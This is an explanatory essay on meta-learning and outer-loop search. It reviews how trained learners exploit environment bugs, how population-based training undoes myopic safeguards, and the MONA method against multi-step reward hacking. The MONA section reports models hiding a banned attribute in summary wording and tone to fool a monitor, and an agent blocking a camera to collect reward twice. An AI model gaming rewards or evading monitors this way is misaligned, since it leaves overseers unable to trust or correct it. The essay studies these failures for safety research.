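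Learners can gain a lot by using such features. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a meta-trained transformer earned substantially more reward than two agents that learned from the same data using Q-learning, a standard method of estimating the value of each action from experience. The paper attributes the gap to priors that the transformer picked up in training, such as the ability to infer which action reverses another. The transformer also found shortcuts to the reward.

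A learner's score does not depend on whether the designers intended the regularities it uses. If actions in the training environments can be reversed, and a certain number on the screen reveals the answer, a learner that relies on either fact will score higher.

### A display that gives the answer away

Suppose a bug in the code that resets the ten-arm game causes a display to show the number of the winning arm after the first pull. A learner that uses the display wins on its first pull one time in ten and collects 10 points. Otherwise it switches to the displayed arm and collects 9. Its average is $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$, far above the 5.5 of a learner that explores without the display, so the outer search will favour it.

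If that learner plays a version of the game where the display shows a random number from 1 to 10, the result depends on how it uses the display. It might trust the display completely, spending all nine remaining pulls on the displayed arm if the first pull fails. That arm is the right one only one time in ten, so the average falls to $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 9 = 1.81$. Any test of this kind would expose the problem immediately.

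A more careful learner tries the displayed arm if it hasn't already done so, and moves on to the remaining arms if that one gives no reward. When the display is accurate, this earns 9.1. When the display is random, following it doesn't lower the expected reward, because it only changes the order in which the learner tries untried arms that are all equally likely to win.

| Learner | Display shows the winning arm | Display shows a random number |
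|---|---|---|
| Ignores the display | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Trusts the display blindly | 9.1 | 1.81 |
| Tries the displayed arm once | 9.1 | 5.5 |

So designers can't tell the careful learner from an honest one by their scores on a clean test. If the display is blank during the test, the two may make exactly the same pulls. If it shows random numbers, a record of the pulls would distinguish them, because after a failed first pull, the careful learner's second pull matches the display nine times in ten, while an honest learner's matches one time in ten. But designers would have to suspect the display to make that comparison, and if they did, they would probably have found the bug already.

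Which of the two exploiting learners emerges depends on how reliable the bug is in training. If the display is always right, both average 9.1 and the search favours neither. If it is instead right in a fraction $q$ of the training games and random in the others, blind trust beats honest exploration only when $q$ is above about 0.51. Trying the displayed arm once beats honest exploration for any $q$ above zero, and beats blind trust for any $q$ below one. An unreliable bug is therefore more awkward than a reliable one, because it favours the learner that passes a clean test.

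Even a very rare bug shifts the ideal strategy. With $q = 0.01$, after a failed first pull, a displayed arm that the learner hasn't yet tried has a 12.1% chance of being the winner, against 11.0% for each of the other eight, so the ideal learner tries it next. This adds only 0.036 points to the average score, while scores in single games vary by about 3 points around the average, so a search with a limited number of trials may well miss this strategy.

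Trained networks seem to weight a signal by how often it was right in training. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, trained transformers to predict the outputs of a formula with five hidden coefficients, given some examples. Half of the training problems came with a hint about the coefficients. In one version the hint was irrelevant one time in ten, and nothing in the input indicated how reliable it was. When these networks had a hint and no examples, they gave the hint a weight of about 0.88. They kept that weight in tests with only relevant hints, where full weight would have been better.

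Examples let a predictor check its hint. Nguyen and colleagues calculated how much this matters for an ideal predictor whose hint is very precise but irrelevant one time in ten. Before the predictor sees any examples, the hint is worth fewer than 5 examples. After it has seen 100, the hint is worth about 83 additional examples, because by then the predictor can tell whether the hint is relevant. The careful learner in the ten-arm game makes a similar check with a single pull.

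Training conditions also affect whether a search produces a learner that checks its environment or one that follows a fixed habit. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) gave recurrent networks a choice between an arm that always paid 0 and an arm whose average payout changed from episode to episode, around a mean of −1. Networks never tried the uncertain arm, even in episodes where it was the better one, if training episodes varied little or if single payouts were too noisy to learn from in the time available. Under other conditions the networks explored first and then chose, and longer episodes favoured exploring.

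Near the boundary between these conditions, Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting point. Some learned to explore, and others never did. If the same holds for bugs, running the same training twice could produce one learner that checks the display and another that ignores it, and we could learn little about one by testing the other.

### An agent that paid for information

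Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) showed in *Learning to reinforcement learn* that an outer search can produce a learner that gives up immediate reward for information. They trained a recurrent network on a game with eleven arms and five pulls per episode. Nine arms gave a reward of 1 and one, the winning arm, gave 5. The position of the winning arm changed at random between episodes. The eleventh arm gave a tenth of the winning arm's number, so a reward of 0.2 meant that arm 2 was the winner. On the first pull, the eleventh arm gave 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the other ten gave 1.4.

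The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first and then the winning arm four times, which earns $0.55 + 4 \times 5 = 20.55$ on average. A learner that ignores the eleventh arm and works through the others in turn averages 11. Two standard bandit algorithms also did worse than the trained agent. UCB tried every arm once, even if it had already found the winner. Thompson sampling searched for the winner among the ordinary arms, although Wang and colleagues had given it the correct starting probabilities.

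The designers included the informative arm on purpose, so the experiment shows that a learner can exploit such a feature, but not that it has exploited one its designers did not anticipate. If the eleventh arm had been a debugging lever left in by mistake, the rewards would have been the same, and the learner would presumably have used the same strategy.

Another of their experiments shows that relying on a regularity can hurt an agent's performance when the regularity disappears. They trained agents on pairs of arms in which one arm gave a reward with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, so pulling either arm also gave information about the other. These agents did better than agents trained on unrelated arms when the two arms were linked in this way, but worse when the arms were unrelated. The reported results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so they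 indicate what a search can find rather than what a typical run produces.

### The objection that this is ordinary theory

Some researchers find these results unsurprising. *Matt Botvinick on the Spontaneous Emergence of Learning*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, reported later work from the same DeepMind group and treated the appearance of a second learning algorithm inside a trained network as an important finding. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was "extremely basic RL theory" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). He argued that the best policy in a bandit problem has to keep track of past rewards, because the agent can't see which arm is best. Since reinforcement learning often finds a near-optimal policy, he thought people should expect a network that first explores and then exploits, and shouldn't change their views when they see one.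 He added that behaviour alone can't show whether a network is searching internally, so the result was no evidence for mesa-optimisation.

The post's author answered that the researchers were surprised themselves, even though all but one had published on machine learning before. This is a weak answer, and Shah seems right on both points. But his objection is about whether the result is news. If, by basic theory, a good policy uses every observation that helps it earn reward, then it will use a faulty display when that helps, so the objection makes the mechanism look more secure.

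In a reply to Shah, a commenter called Vaniver pointed to a more important limit. Vaniver distinguished between a system that already knows what to do in many environments and only has to work out which one it is in ("location"), and a system that gains new abilities as it runs ("learning"). The careful learner in the ten-arm game is doing the first, since its training included accurate displays and it only has to find out whether this display is accurate. The Bayesian account covers such cases well. It is much less useful for features that never occurred in training, because the ideal learner's prior gives them zero probability, and what a real network does with them depends on how it generalises. Vaniver also noted that the two kinds blur into each other, and that anyone whose safety case relies on a system's lack of ability should worry about both.

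Wang and colleagues showed an agent two pictures, one of which earned a reward throughout the episode while the other brought a penalty. The pictures swapped sides at random, and the agent had up to ten choices. In the test, the weights were frozen and the pictures had not appeared in training. A successful agent guessed on the first choice and then picked the right picture every time, although only 43% of training runs reached top performance even with the better of two network designs. The agent had learned in training that one of the two pictures would be rewarded, and it used its first choice to find out which. By analogy, a learner trained among many different leaks might learn to look for leaks in general and then find a kind that no training environment contained. This is still a conjecture, because the designers had again put the structure into the picture task.

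## Can an outer search make a learner exploit something it was built to ignore?

Designers can stop a learner from exploiting certain features by training it so that using them never increases the reward it is trained on. For example, a learner that optimises only its immediate reward has no reason to change its surroundings to score better later. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether such a learner stays short-sighted when an outer search also shapes it. They kept the task and the score the same and changed only the training method.

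"Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change in a learner's data that the learner itself causes. Their main example is a news site whose recommender is scored on how well it predicts which articles users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better, which is all the designers want, or by changing the users, for instance by driving away those who are hard to predict.

An incentive for some behaviour is "present" if the behaviour would raise the score. It is "revealed" to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and "hidden" otherwise. The learner "pursues" the incentive if it behaves that way. On the news site, the incentive to drive users away is present whenever some users are easier to predict than others. It can stay hidden from a recommender that learns from each click separately, because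 its training doesn't reflect who comes back. An outer search that compares recommenders after many clicks may reveal it. Even then, a recommender may not pursue it, perhaps because it can't learn which articles drive people away.

A learner can therefore behave well in a complicated task even when the incentive to misbehave has been revealed to it. To avoid this ambiguity, Krueger and his co-authors built very simple tasks, called unit tests, where they could be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it.

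### Population-based training

Their main outer search was population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). It tunes hyperparameters, the settings that training itself doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The method trains many models in parallel and adjusts their hyperparameters as they train, so it can find a schedule of settings instead of one fixed choice.

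After a fixed number of training steps, called the interval, the version that Krueger and colleagues used does three things:

1. It scores every learner.
2. It overwrites the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, including both their weights and their hyperparameters.
3. It makes small random changes to everyone's hyperparameters.

Here the search copies learners' weights many times in a single run, whereas most methods for tuning hyperparameters influence them only indirectly. A behaviour that raises the score can therefore spread through the population even if each learner's own training discourages it.

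### A game against one's past self

The clearest of the tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The learner plays against its own previous move, which it can't see. Its reward is

$$R = [\text{cooperated last time}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\text{cooperates now}] - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. This gives four possible payoffs:

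| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating, but it also lowers the next reward by 1, whatever the learner does on that step. A learner that always defects earns −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0.

The learner's policy was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. It trained with REINFORCE, a standard rule that makes an action more likely if it led to a high reward, and counted only the reward for the current step. Such a learner should defect, which is what the designers wanted in this test. Cooperation counts as failure because the learner would be giving up reward now to improve its situation later.

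Without an outer search, the learners almost always passed. With population-based training, they often cooperated most of the time. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found the effect only when the population was large enough and the intervals between rounds of copying were short enough. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners, and short intervals give the search more chances to copy them.

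The payoffs explain why the two levels of training disagree. Let $p$ be the learner's probability of cooperating now, and $p'$ its probability of cooperating at the previous step. Its expected reward is

$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The learner's own training rule adjusts $p$ after the previous move has happened, so it treats $p'$ as fixed. Raising $p$ by 0.1 then lowers the expected reward by 0.05, which pushes the learner towards defection. The outer search uses the same reward to compare whole learners. A learner's policy changes little from one step to the next, so $p'$ is close to $p$ and the expected reward is close to $(p-1)/2$. A learner whose $p$ is higher by 0.1 therefore receives about 0.05 more reward, and the outer search pushes towards cooperation.

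This also explains a surprising result. Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, when the search received only one reward from each learner and so could not add up rewards over time. Krueger and his co-authors illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the search copies it over another learner. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the previous move in its own game was cooperation, while the original defector drops to −1/2. The search replaces the original with the copy, which changes nothing because both defect. Both then earn −1/2 while the three cooperators earn 0, and within a few more steps the search has replaced both defectors with cooperators.

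### Two control experiments

The outer search could thus produce cooperation either by rewarding results over a longer period or by picking up the link between a learner's current and previous moves. Krueger and colleagues tested each possibility separately.

First, they replaced population-based training with REINFORCE as the outer loop, which adjusted the learner's policy to maximise its total reward over the whole interval. Cooperation appeared again, but only when the interval was longer than one step. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the evolutionary copying in population-based training.

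For the second, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning on immediate rewards alone. The learner chose at random one time in ten and otherwise took the action with the higher estimated value. If its previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But a learner that mostly repeats itself mostly sees cases where its current move matches its previous one, and in those cases defecting earns −1/2 and cooperating earns 0. In 3 of 5 runs the two estimates stayed close together, and the learner cooperated 80–90% of the time.

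The Q-learning result is weaker than that ratio suggests. In a larger set that included those five runs, 10 of 30 failed. The failures also needed an artificial start, with the initial "previous move" always set to cooperation and a made-up memory of earning −1/2 by defecting. Without this start, the learner always learned to defect. Still, some failures lasted 50,000 steps, so a rule that looks short-sighted can reward long-term behaviour even without an outer search.

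The other unit test was a prediction problem with two random targets, both averaging zero. The penalty is the squared error, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second target, the first target becomes exactly zero at the next step. (The paper's introduction describes the targets the other way round, but its formal definition and plotted results agree with this version.) A prediction just above 0.5 immediately adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error, but removes the first target's whole variance from the next step's error. Ordinary training kept the second prediction low, while population-based training often raised it.

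### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then built a rough model of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on an article. Showing an article always makes that type of user more interested in similar articles. It also changes how often users of that type come back, depending on how much the article interests them. The recommender is a small neural network trained only to predict the current click.

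The population had 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the users. Every ten steps, the search replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate, without changing any hyperparameters. The experiment had 20 trials with this outer search and 20 without it, using the same random seeds. The outer search made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and increased the total change in interests.

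A more accurate recommender might change its users more for ordinary reasons, so Krueger and his co-authors also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. They concluded that only relatively strong learners pick up on the incentive. That may be right, but accuracy is partly a result of drift in this simulation. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps, and a single type should be easier to predict. The comparison therefore can't cleanly separate skilful recommenders from those that ended up with an easy audience.

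The result also depended on the simulation's settings. It held when the starting audience was spread roughly evenly across types and when the mix of users changed faster than their interests did. Recommendations change users under the simulation's rules, so drift happened with both training methods, and the experiment shows only that an outer search can increase it.

### Moving learners between environments

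Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If there are more learners than steps between selections, no learner revisits a copy before the next selection.

In the game, a cooperating learner still gives up 1/2, but the extra point at the next step goes to whichever rival takes its place, so the outer search is less likely to favour cooperation. Context swapping reduced undesirable behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both unit tests, and all the Q-learning runs passed. One exception was that learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were 10 of them and the interval was one step.

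On the simulated news site, context swapping made no significant difference to the drift under population-based training, and it slowed learning when population-based training wasn't used. Krueger and his co-authors think this is because each copy of the site develops its own audience, so the best recommendation in one may be a poor one in another. In the game, the copies differ only in the last move, which the learner can't see. This explanation is plausible, though no experiment tested it. It suggests that context swapping will be least useful where a learner has lasting effects on its surroundings, which is where designers would most want it.

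In all these tasks, the researchers planted the opportunity and made it easy to find. The learners in the game did not work anything out about it, since their policies were single numbers and the outer search spread the numbers that scored well. The study is strong evidence that an outer search can overrule a learner's own training rule, but it does not show how often this happens in realistic systems.

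### How far ahead does training look?

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, uses these results to distinguish two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode" is the natural unit the designers choose to reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The "incentivised episode" is the period over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, but it can be much longer than a conversation.

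In the game against one's past self, the intuitive episode was a single step, but population-based training made the incentivised episode longer because a learner's earlier moves affected whether the search copied or overwrote it. Designers who want a short-sighted learner therefore have to examine the whole training process, including any selection between learners.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

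Since 2020, researchers have developed short-sighted training into a proposed safeguard for more capable systems. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, aim to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps to set up. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to all the rewards that follow it. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, adjusts an action $a$ in a situation $s$ only according to

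$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must judge the action without seeing its outcome. An agent can therefore learn a long-term plan if each step makes sense to the overseer, but it gains nothing from a plan that pays off in ways the overseer didn't foresee.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both in the main experiments. In one setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Its code passed these but did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on the separate ones.

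In another setting, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and changing only the nationality on an application greatly reduced its reward. It had learned to hide the nationality in the wording of its summaries. When trained with MONA, the model scored about as well as the financial information allowed, and changing the nationality made no difference.

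The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode when a box went in. Agents given ordinary training blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward twice, but agents trained with MONA did not.

The safeguard fails if information about outcomes gets into the approval. For the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried judging each summary by having a separate model with fixed weights make the decision, then checking the result. The trained model learned to hint at the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, which led the other model to the decision that earned the reward.

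Getting good approval from a learned overseer is also difficult. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the grid task but replaced the perfect overseer with small classifiers trained on examples. In the original researchers' released results, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA. Heath's best run with a learned overseer also had no reward hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with a perfect overseer. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. His runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, which lasted about a million steps, and he ran most configurations only once.

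### Could an outer search undo the safeguard?

An outer search probably can, although neither study of MONA used one. MONA controls how an agent learns from its own rewards, as did the short-sighted rule in the game against one's past self. Suppose a team trains a hundred MONA agents on the grid task and regularly replaces the rest with copies of those that earn the highest total reward. An agent that happens to block the camera earns almost twice as much as an honest one, so the search would copy it.

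Scoring agents on single steps wouldn't necessarily solve this. The reward for the second box is immediate, but an agent gets it only if it blocked the camera earlier. Similarly, with the one-step interval in Krueger and colleagues' game, a learner's current reward depended on what it had already done.

An outer search could also switch the safeguard off directly. Farquhar and colleagues describe a variant of MONA with an adjustable horizon, the number of steps over which the agent's training counts rewards. In the grid task, longer horizons tended to improve performance but also made camera-blocking more common. Scoring an automatic search over horizons on total reward therefore favours longer ones. People can act as an outer search too. MONA agents usually score lower than ordinary ones, so a team that compares finished models on measured scores alone will tend to discard them.

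How much this matters depends on whether multi-step reward hacks appear often enough for a search to find them. In the programming task, the models tried such strategies during MONA training, though the training didn't reinforce them. When the researchers started the grid task with an agent that already blocked the camera, MONA trained the habit out of it. But in the repeated game, each learner's own training also pushed against cooperation, and the outer search still produced it when the population was large and the intervals were short. A team that picks the best of five finished runs applies much weaker selection than a search that copies weights between a thousand learners at every step.

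The risk also exists without any deliberate outer search. In a blog post on MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that an agent could reason about its own goals and take a single action that commits its later self to pursuing them. MONA gives it no incentive to do so, but training might, for other reasons, favour agents that think this way. They consider this a reasonable concern but not an inevitable outcome.

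## Do learning rules found by search depend on quirks of their training tasks?

Researchers can fairly easily measure how much a learned update rule depends on its training conditions. They can use the finished rule to train any number of new networks, then train identical networks with a hand-written rule and compare the results.

### How a learned update rule works

A neural network learns by changing its weights $\phi$ in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. At step $t$ the training program computes the gradient $g_t$, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Plain gradient descent then applies

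$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - \alpha\, g_t$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A learned rule replaces the last term with the output of a small network $U$, which has weights $\theta$ of its own:

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - U_\theta(g_t, \ldots)$$

The dots stand for any other inputs the designers supply, such as running averages of past gradients, the current loss or the fraction of the run completed. The outer search picks a task, starts a network from random weights and uses the rule to train it for $N$ steps. The rule's score is either the average loss over the run or the loss at the end. The search then adjusts $\theta$ and repeats this over many training runs.

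Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, trained a small recurrent network in this way and applied it separately to every weight. They wanted a specialised rule, and cited a no-free-lunch theorem to argue that specialisation is the only way to do better in general. In one experiment, they trained the rule on a network with 20 hidden units that was learning to recognise handwritten digits over 100 steps. The rule beat the standard hand-written rules on that task, and still did when they ran it for 200 steps, doubled the number of units or added a second layer. But it had only been trained on networks with sigmoid units, which squash their input into a smooth S-shaped curve, and it failed when they switched to ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero and leave positive ones unchanged.

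### VeLO and the limits of its training

The obvious remedy was to train the rules on more tasks. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained one rule, *VeLO*, on randomly generated combinations of network type, dataset and loss, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computation (a TPU is Google's machine-learning chip). On a benchmark of 83 fairly small tasks, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all of them, and more than four times faster on about half, with no settings for the user to tune.

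VeLO relied heavily on the length of the run, which the user had to declare in advance, and *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) lists this requirement as a caveat. Metz and colleagues varied the declared length and found that the loss always dropped steeply just before the end. Since VeLO was trained only to reduce the final loss, the loss could level off or even rise in the middle of a run. Anyone who stopped a run early would presumably get a poor network.

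VeLO's other failures also followed the boundaries of its training:

- **Size.** Performance fell behind hand-tuned rules above roughly 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion weights VeLO was unstable and did worse than an untuned standard rule. Few of its training tasks were even 5% of the 500-million size, partly because the team had sampled quick tasks more often to save computing time.
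- **Length.** No training run exceeded 200,000 steps. On a network that predicted properties of crystals, VeLO was far better than the tuned alternative up to about 150,000 steps, but runs of 200,000 steps or more ended with a worse network than shorter ones.
- **Starting point.** Every training run began from random weights. When Metz and colleagues gave VeLO a network that another rule had partly trained, the loss jumped immediately. Continuing a run beyond its declared end was the worst of the methods they compared in 52% of 620 tasks.
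- **Kind of task.** Training had included no reinforcement learning. In one such test, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still.

VeLO also diverged on many runs with a language model of 100 million weights. The signals inside the model kept growing until the computer's arithmetic lost precision. Metz and colleagues fixed this with weight decay, a standard method that keeps shrinking the weights, and thought the growth probably came from runs much larger than those VeLO was trained on. That seems likely, because growth of this kind would do little damage in a short run and so would hardly have affected the rule's score.

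### Where learned update rules stand now

Later rules depend less on run length and size, though they have had much less training than VeLO. Celo2, a rule by Moudgil and colleagues, rescales every update to a standard size and leaves the learning rate and its schedule to the user. An earlier version that learned its own schedule had not generalised to large tasks. Celo2 was trained on runs of at most 2,000 steps, yet it beat both VeLO and tuned AdamW (a common variant of Adam) over 50,000 steps of image classification. It also matched AdamW at training agents to play Atari games, where VeLO stalled. However, someone has to tune a learning rate again, which VeLO was meant to avoid.

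Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, wrote that learned rules still often could not compete with hand-designed ones, and blamed training that favours short runs. Their method moves computing time to the longer runs in which a rule starts to fail, and it improved two kinds of learned rule on long runs in language and image tasks. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026), a rule trained on runs of only 160 steps remained effective over 100,000 steps on language tasks it had not been trained on.

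So a rule trained on short runs can still work on long ones. Its performance also depends on what its designers allow it to compute. With the right restrictions, a rule trained on four small tasks did better at large scale than VeLO, which was trained on an enormous variety of tasks.

### Taking the rules apart

These tests show where a rule fails but not what it has learned. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) examines the internal workings of four rules, each trained on a single task. The tasks were linear regression, minimising a function with a curved valley, and training two small classifiers, one on handwritten digits. Each rule was a recurrent network that received only the gradient.

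For any internal state of a rule, they could plot the weight change the rule would make against the size of the gradient. A straight line means plain gradient descent, and its slope is the learning rate. They also looked for states in which the rule would settle if the gradient stayed constant, because linear equations can describe its behaviour near those states.

Most of the mechanisms found in the four rules were familiar. All four had developed momentum, which carries some of the movement from previous steps into the next. Partway through its training on regression, one rule matched the best possible momentum settings for that task almost exactly, and with more training it did better than momentum alone. The rules could also limit their response to very large gradients, as engineers do with gradient clipping. Two of them changed their learning rate over time on their own schedule, even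 when the gradient they received was zero.

The new mechanism lowered the learning rate after a series of large gradients. Adam and similar rules do this by dividing by a running average of gradient sizes. In three of the learned rules, large gradients instead pushed the internal state towards regions where the rule responded less strongly to any gradient. The fourth, trained on digits, did this differently. It also seemed to give different layers of the network different learning rates, although its inputs did not identify each weight's layer. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this last finding is only a correlation.

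The details of each rule depended on its training task. The regression rule hardly clipped its gradients, while the curved-valley rule clipped them strongly, probably because its task had occasional very steep slopes. This dependence was sensible, and an engineer with the same information might have made the same choices.

The digit rule made smaller changes as the gradient grew beyond a certain size. This happened in several rules trained from different random starting points, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues could not say what purpose it served, if any. If an oddity of the training code caused it, a plot of the rule's responses would not show that.

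### Discovered reinforcement learning rules

An update rule for reinforcement learning has a harder task, because it must use rewards to work out what an agent should have done. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for a complete rule. At every step the agent outputs its action probabilities and 30 other numbers with no assigned meaning. The rule receives the reward, whether the episode has ended, the probability of the chosen action and those 30 numbers. It outputs how to adjust that probability and what the numbers should have been. It doesn't receive the screen or which action was chosen, so it can be applied to any game.

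The training environments were 15 toy problems, mostly grids with objects to collect, plus chains in which the first action decides a reward that arrives only at the end. The 30 numbers came to encode how much future reward to expect, which human-designed methods usually predict explicitly. The rule beat A2C, a standard human-designed method, on most of these environments. It scored better than humans on 14 Atari games but did worse than A2C on Atari overall. It learned slowly in *Breakout* and settled early on a poor strategy in *Yars' Revenge*.

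The learning rule that Oh and colleagues found improved quickly on Atari as they added training environments, and the delayed-reward chains helped especially. They warned that a rule discovered from data may pick up unintended bias from its environments, but thought this unlikely for their own rule because it received so little information about any particular environment.

The successor, DiscoRL, which Oh and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, still uses predictions without assigned meaning but trains on full-scale games. They trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it unchanged on two other collections, one of procedurally generated games and one of 3D tasks. They then added both collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested the two rules on three further games. They report that the rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods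 on a number of benchmarks, and that training on more numerous, varied and complex environments produced a stronger rule. Some of the discovered predictions were forecasts of large rewards, and others of how undecided the agent's later choices would be.

Two independent studies of Disco103 give a more mixed picture. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used it to train small agents for 4 million steps on six games, and compared it with DQN, a well-known human-designed method from 2015. He also discovered a rule of his own using 16 games whose physics and rewards came from random neural networks. Average final scores, where higher is better, were:

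| Game | Disco103 | DQN | Gaspard's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 | −227 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 | 47 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 | 178 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 | 189 |

The last four are Atari games that were used in discovering Disco103, yet it still did worse than DQN on two of them. But DeepMind's agents were large, learned from images and played for 200 million steps, while Gaspard's agents received the 128 bytes of the console's memory. In the final test, he also let DQN always choose its best action, while the agents trained with the learned rules still chose partly at random. The comparison suggests that the type of agent and the length of training matter as well as the game, but it can't separate these causes with five agents per game and large differences between them.

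Gaspard's own rule beat its untrained starting version on all 26 games he tried, including the six above, so a rule can evidently learn something general from random games with no recognisable content. But the random games' episodes lasted only 128 steps and gave a reward at every step, which he suspects left few chances to learn about long delays. In Acrobot, where an agent has to build up momentum before it can reach the goal, his rule had almost no success after 500,000 steps, though four of five agents had learned to reach the goal by 4 million.

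Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested what Disco103's memory, which persists through an agent's training, is for. Multiplying every reward in a game by a constant doesn't change which strategy is best, but it can disrupt a learning rule. In a simple game of catching a ball, Disco103 worked with multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, the rule worked only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The memory seems to help the rule adjust to the size of the rewards in the current game.

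Luo then gave a new agent, whose rewards were multiplied by 0.001, the memory from a run at the opposite extreme. The agent scored 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect play, compared with 0.90 when given memory from a matching run. When Luo restored the mismatched memory after every update, the score fell to 0.02. So a rule whose weights are frozen can still adapt to a new environment through its memory, and can do badly when that memory comes from a very different environment.

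### Programs evolved from scratch

The learning rules described so far are neural networks, which are hard to read. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), the outer search evolved short programs built from simple mathematical operations, so people could read what it found. Each program has three parts. `Setup` prepares the memory, `Predict` produces an answer from an example, and `Learn` uses the correct answer to adjust the memory. The evaluation code then scores the program on a second set of examples, running `Predict` but not `Learn`.

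In one experiment, a small neural network with fixed weights generated the correct answers. When the search used a single such task, the evolved program contained that network's weights as constants, so it could solve the task without learning anything. With 100 tasks, each based on different weights, copying one set of weights no longer worked, and the search reinvented gradient descent for a two-layer network, including the calculation that passes errors back through the layers. This is the clearest demonstration here that variety in training changes what a search produces.

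In other experiments, the programs found by search varied with the amount of data and the number of passes through it. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 searches produced a program that added random noise inside the network, a known protection against memorising the data, compared with none of 30 when there were 800 examples. With only 10 passes through the data, all 30 searches produced a learning rate that shrinks during training, which happened much less often with 100 passes.

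The best program from the main search also relied on a detail of the evaluation code. It kept a running sum of all the weights it had used during training, which tends to give better predictions than the final weights alone. `Predict` ended by replacing the current weights with this sum, and `Learn` began by restoring them. The swap had no effect during training because the two parts alternate. `Learn` never runs during scoring, so the program used the sum to make its predictions.

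### Has anyone documented a true exploit?

A learned update rule would be exploiting its environment if it scored better in training because of, for example, a data-loading bug that shows test examples during training or a rounding error that makes the recorded loss too low. VeLO's use of the declared run length doesn't qualify, because its designers supplied that number so that the rule could adjust to it. A rule's failure on larger models doesn't qualify either, because the feature that caused the failure didn't improve the rule's score in training.

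None of these studies reports a harmful exploit of that kind. The swap in *AutoML-Zero* comes closest. The researchers knew that `Learn` does not run during scoring, but presumably did not expect a program to use this to detect that training was over. The swap was harmless, because adding up weights is a legitimate technique similar to averaging them, and the program also beat a hand-designed network on images from three other datasets. The program would lose the benefit in a system that keeps learning from every example, because `Learn` would keep running between predictions.

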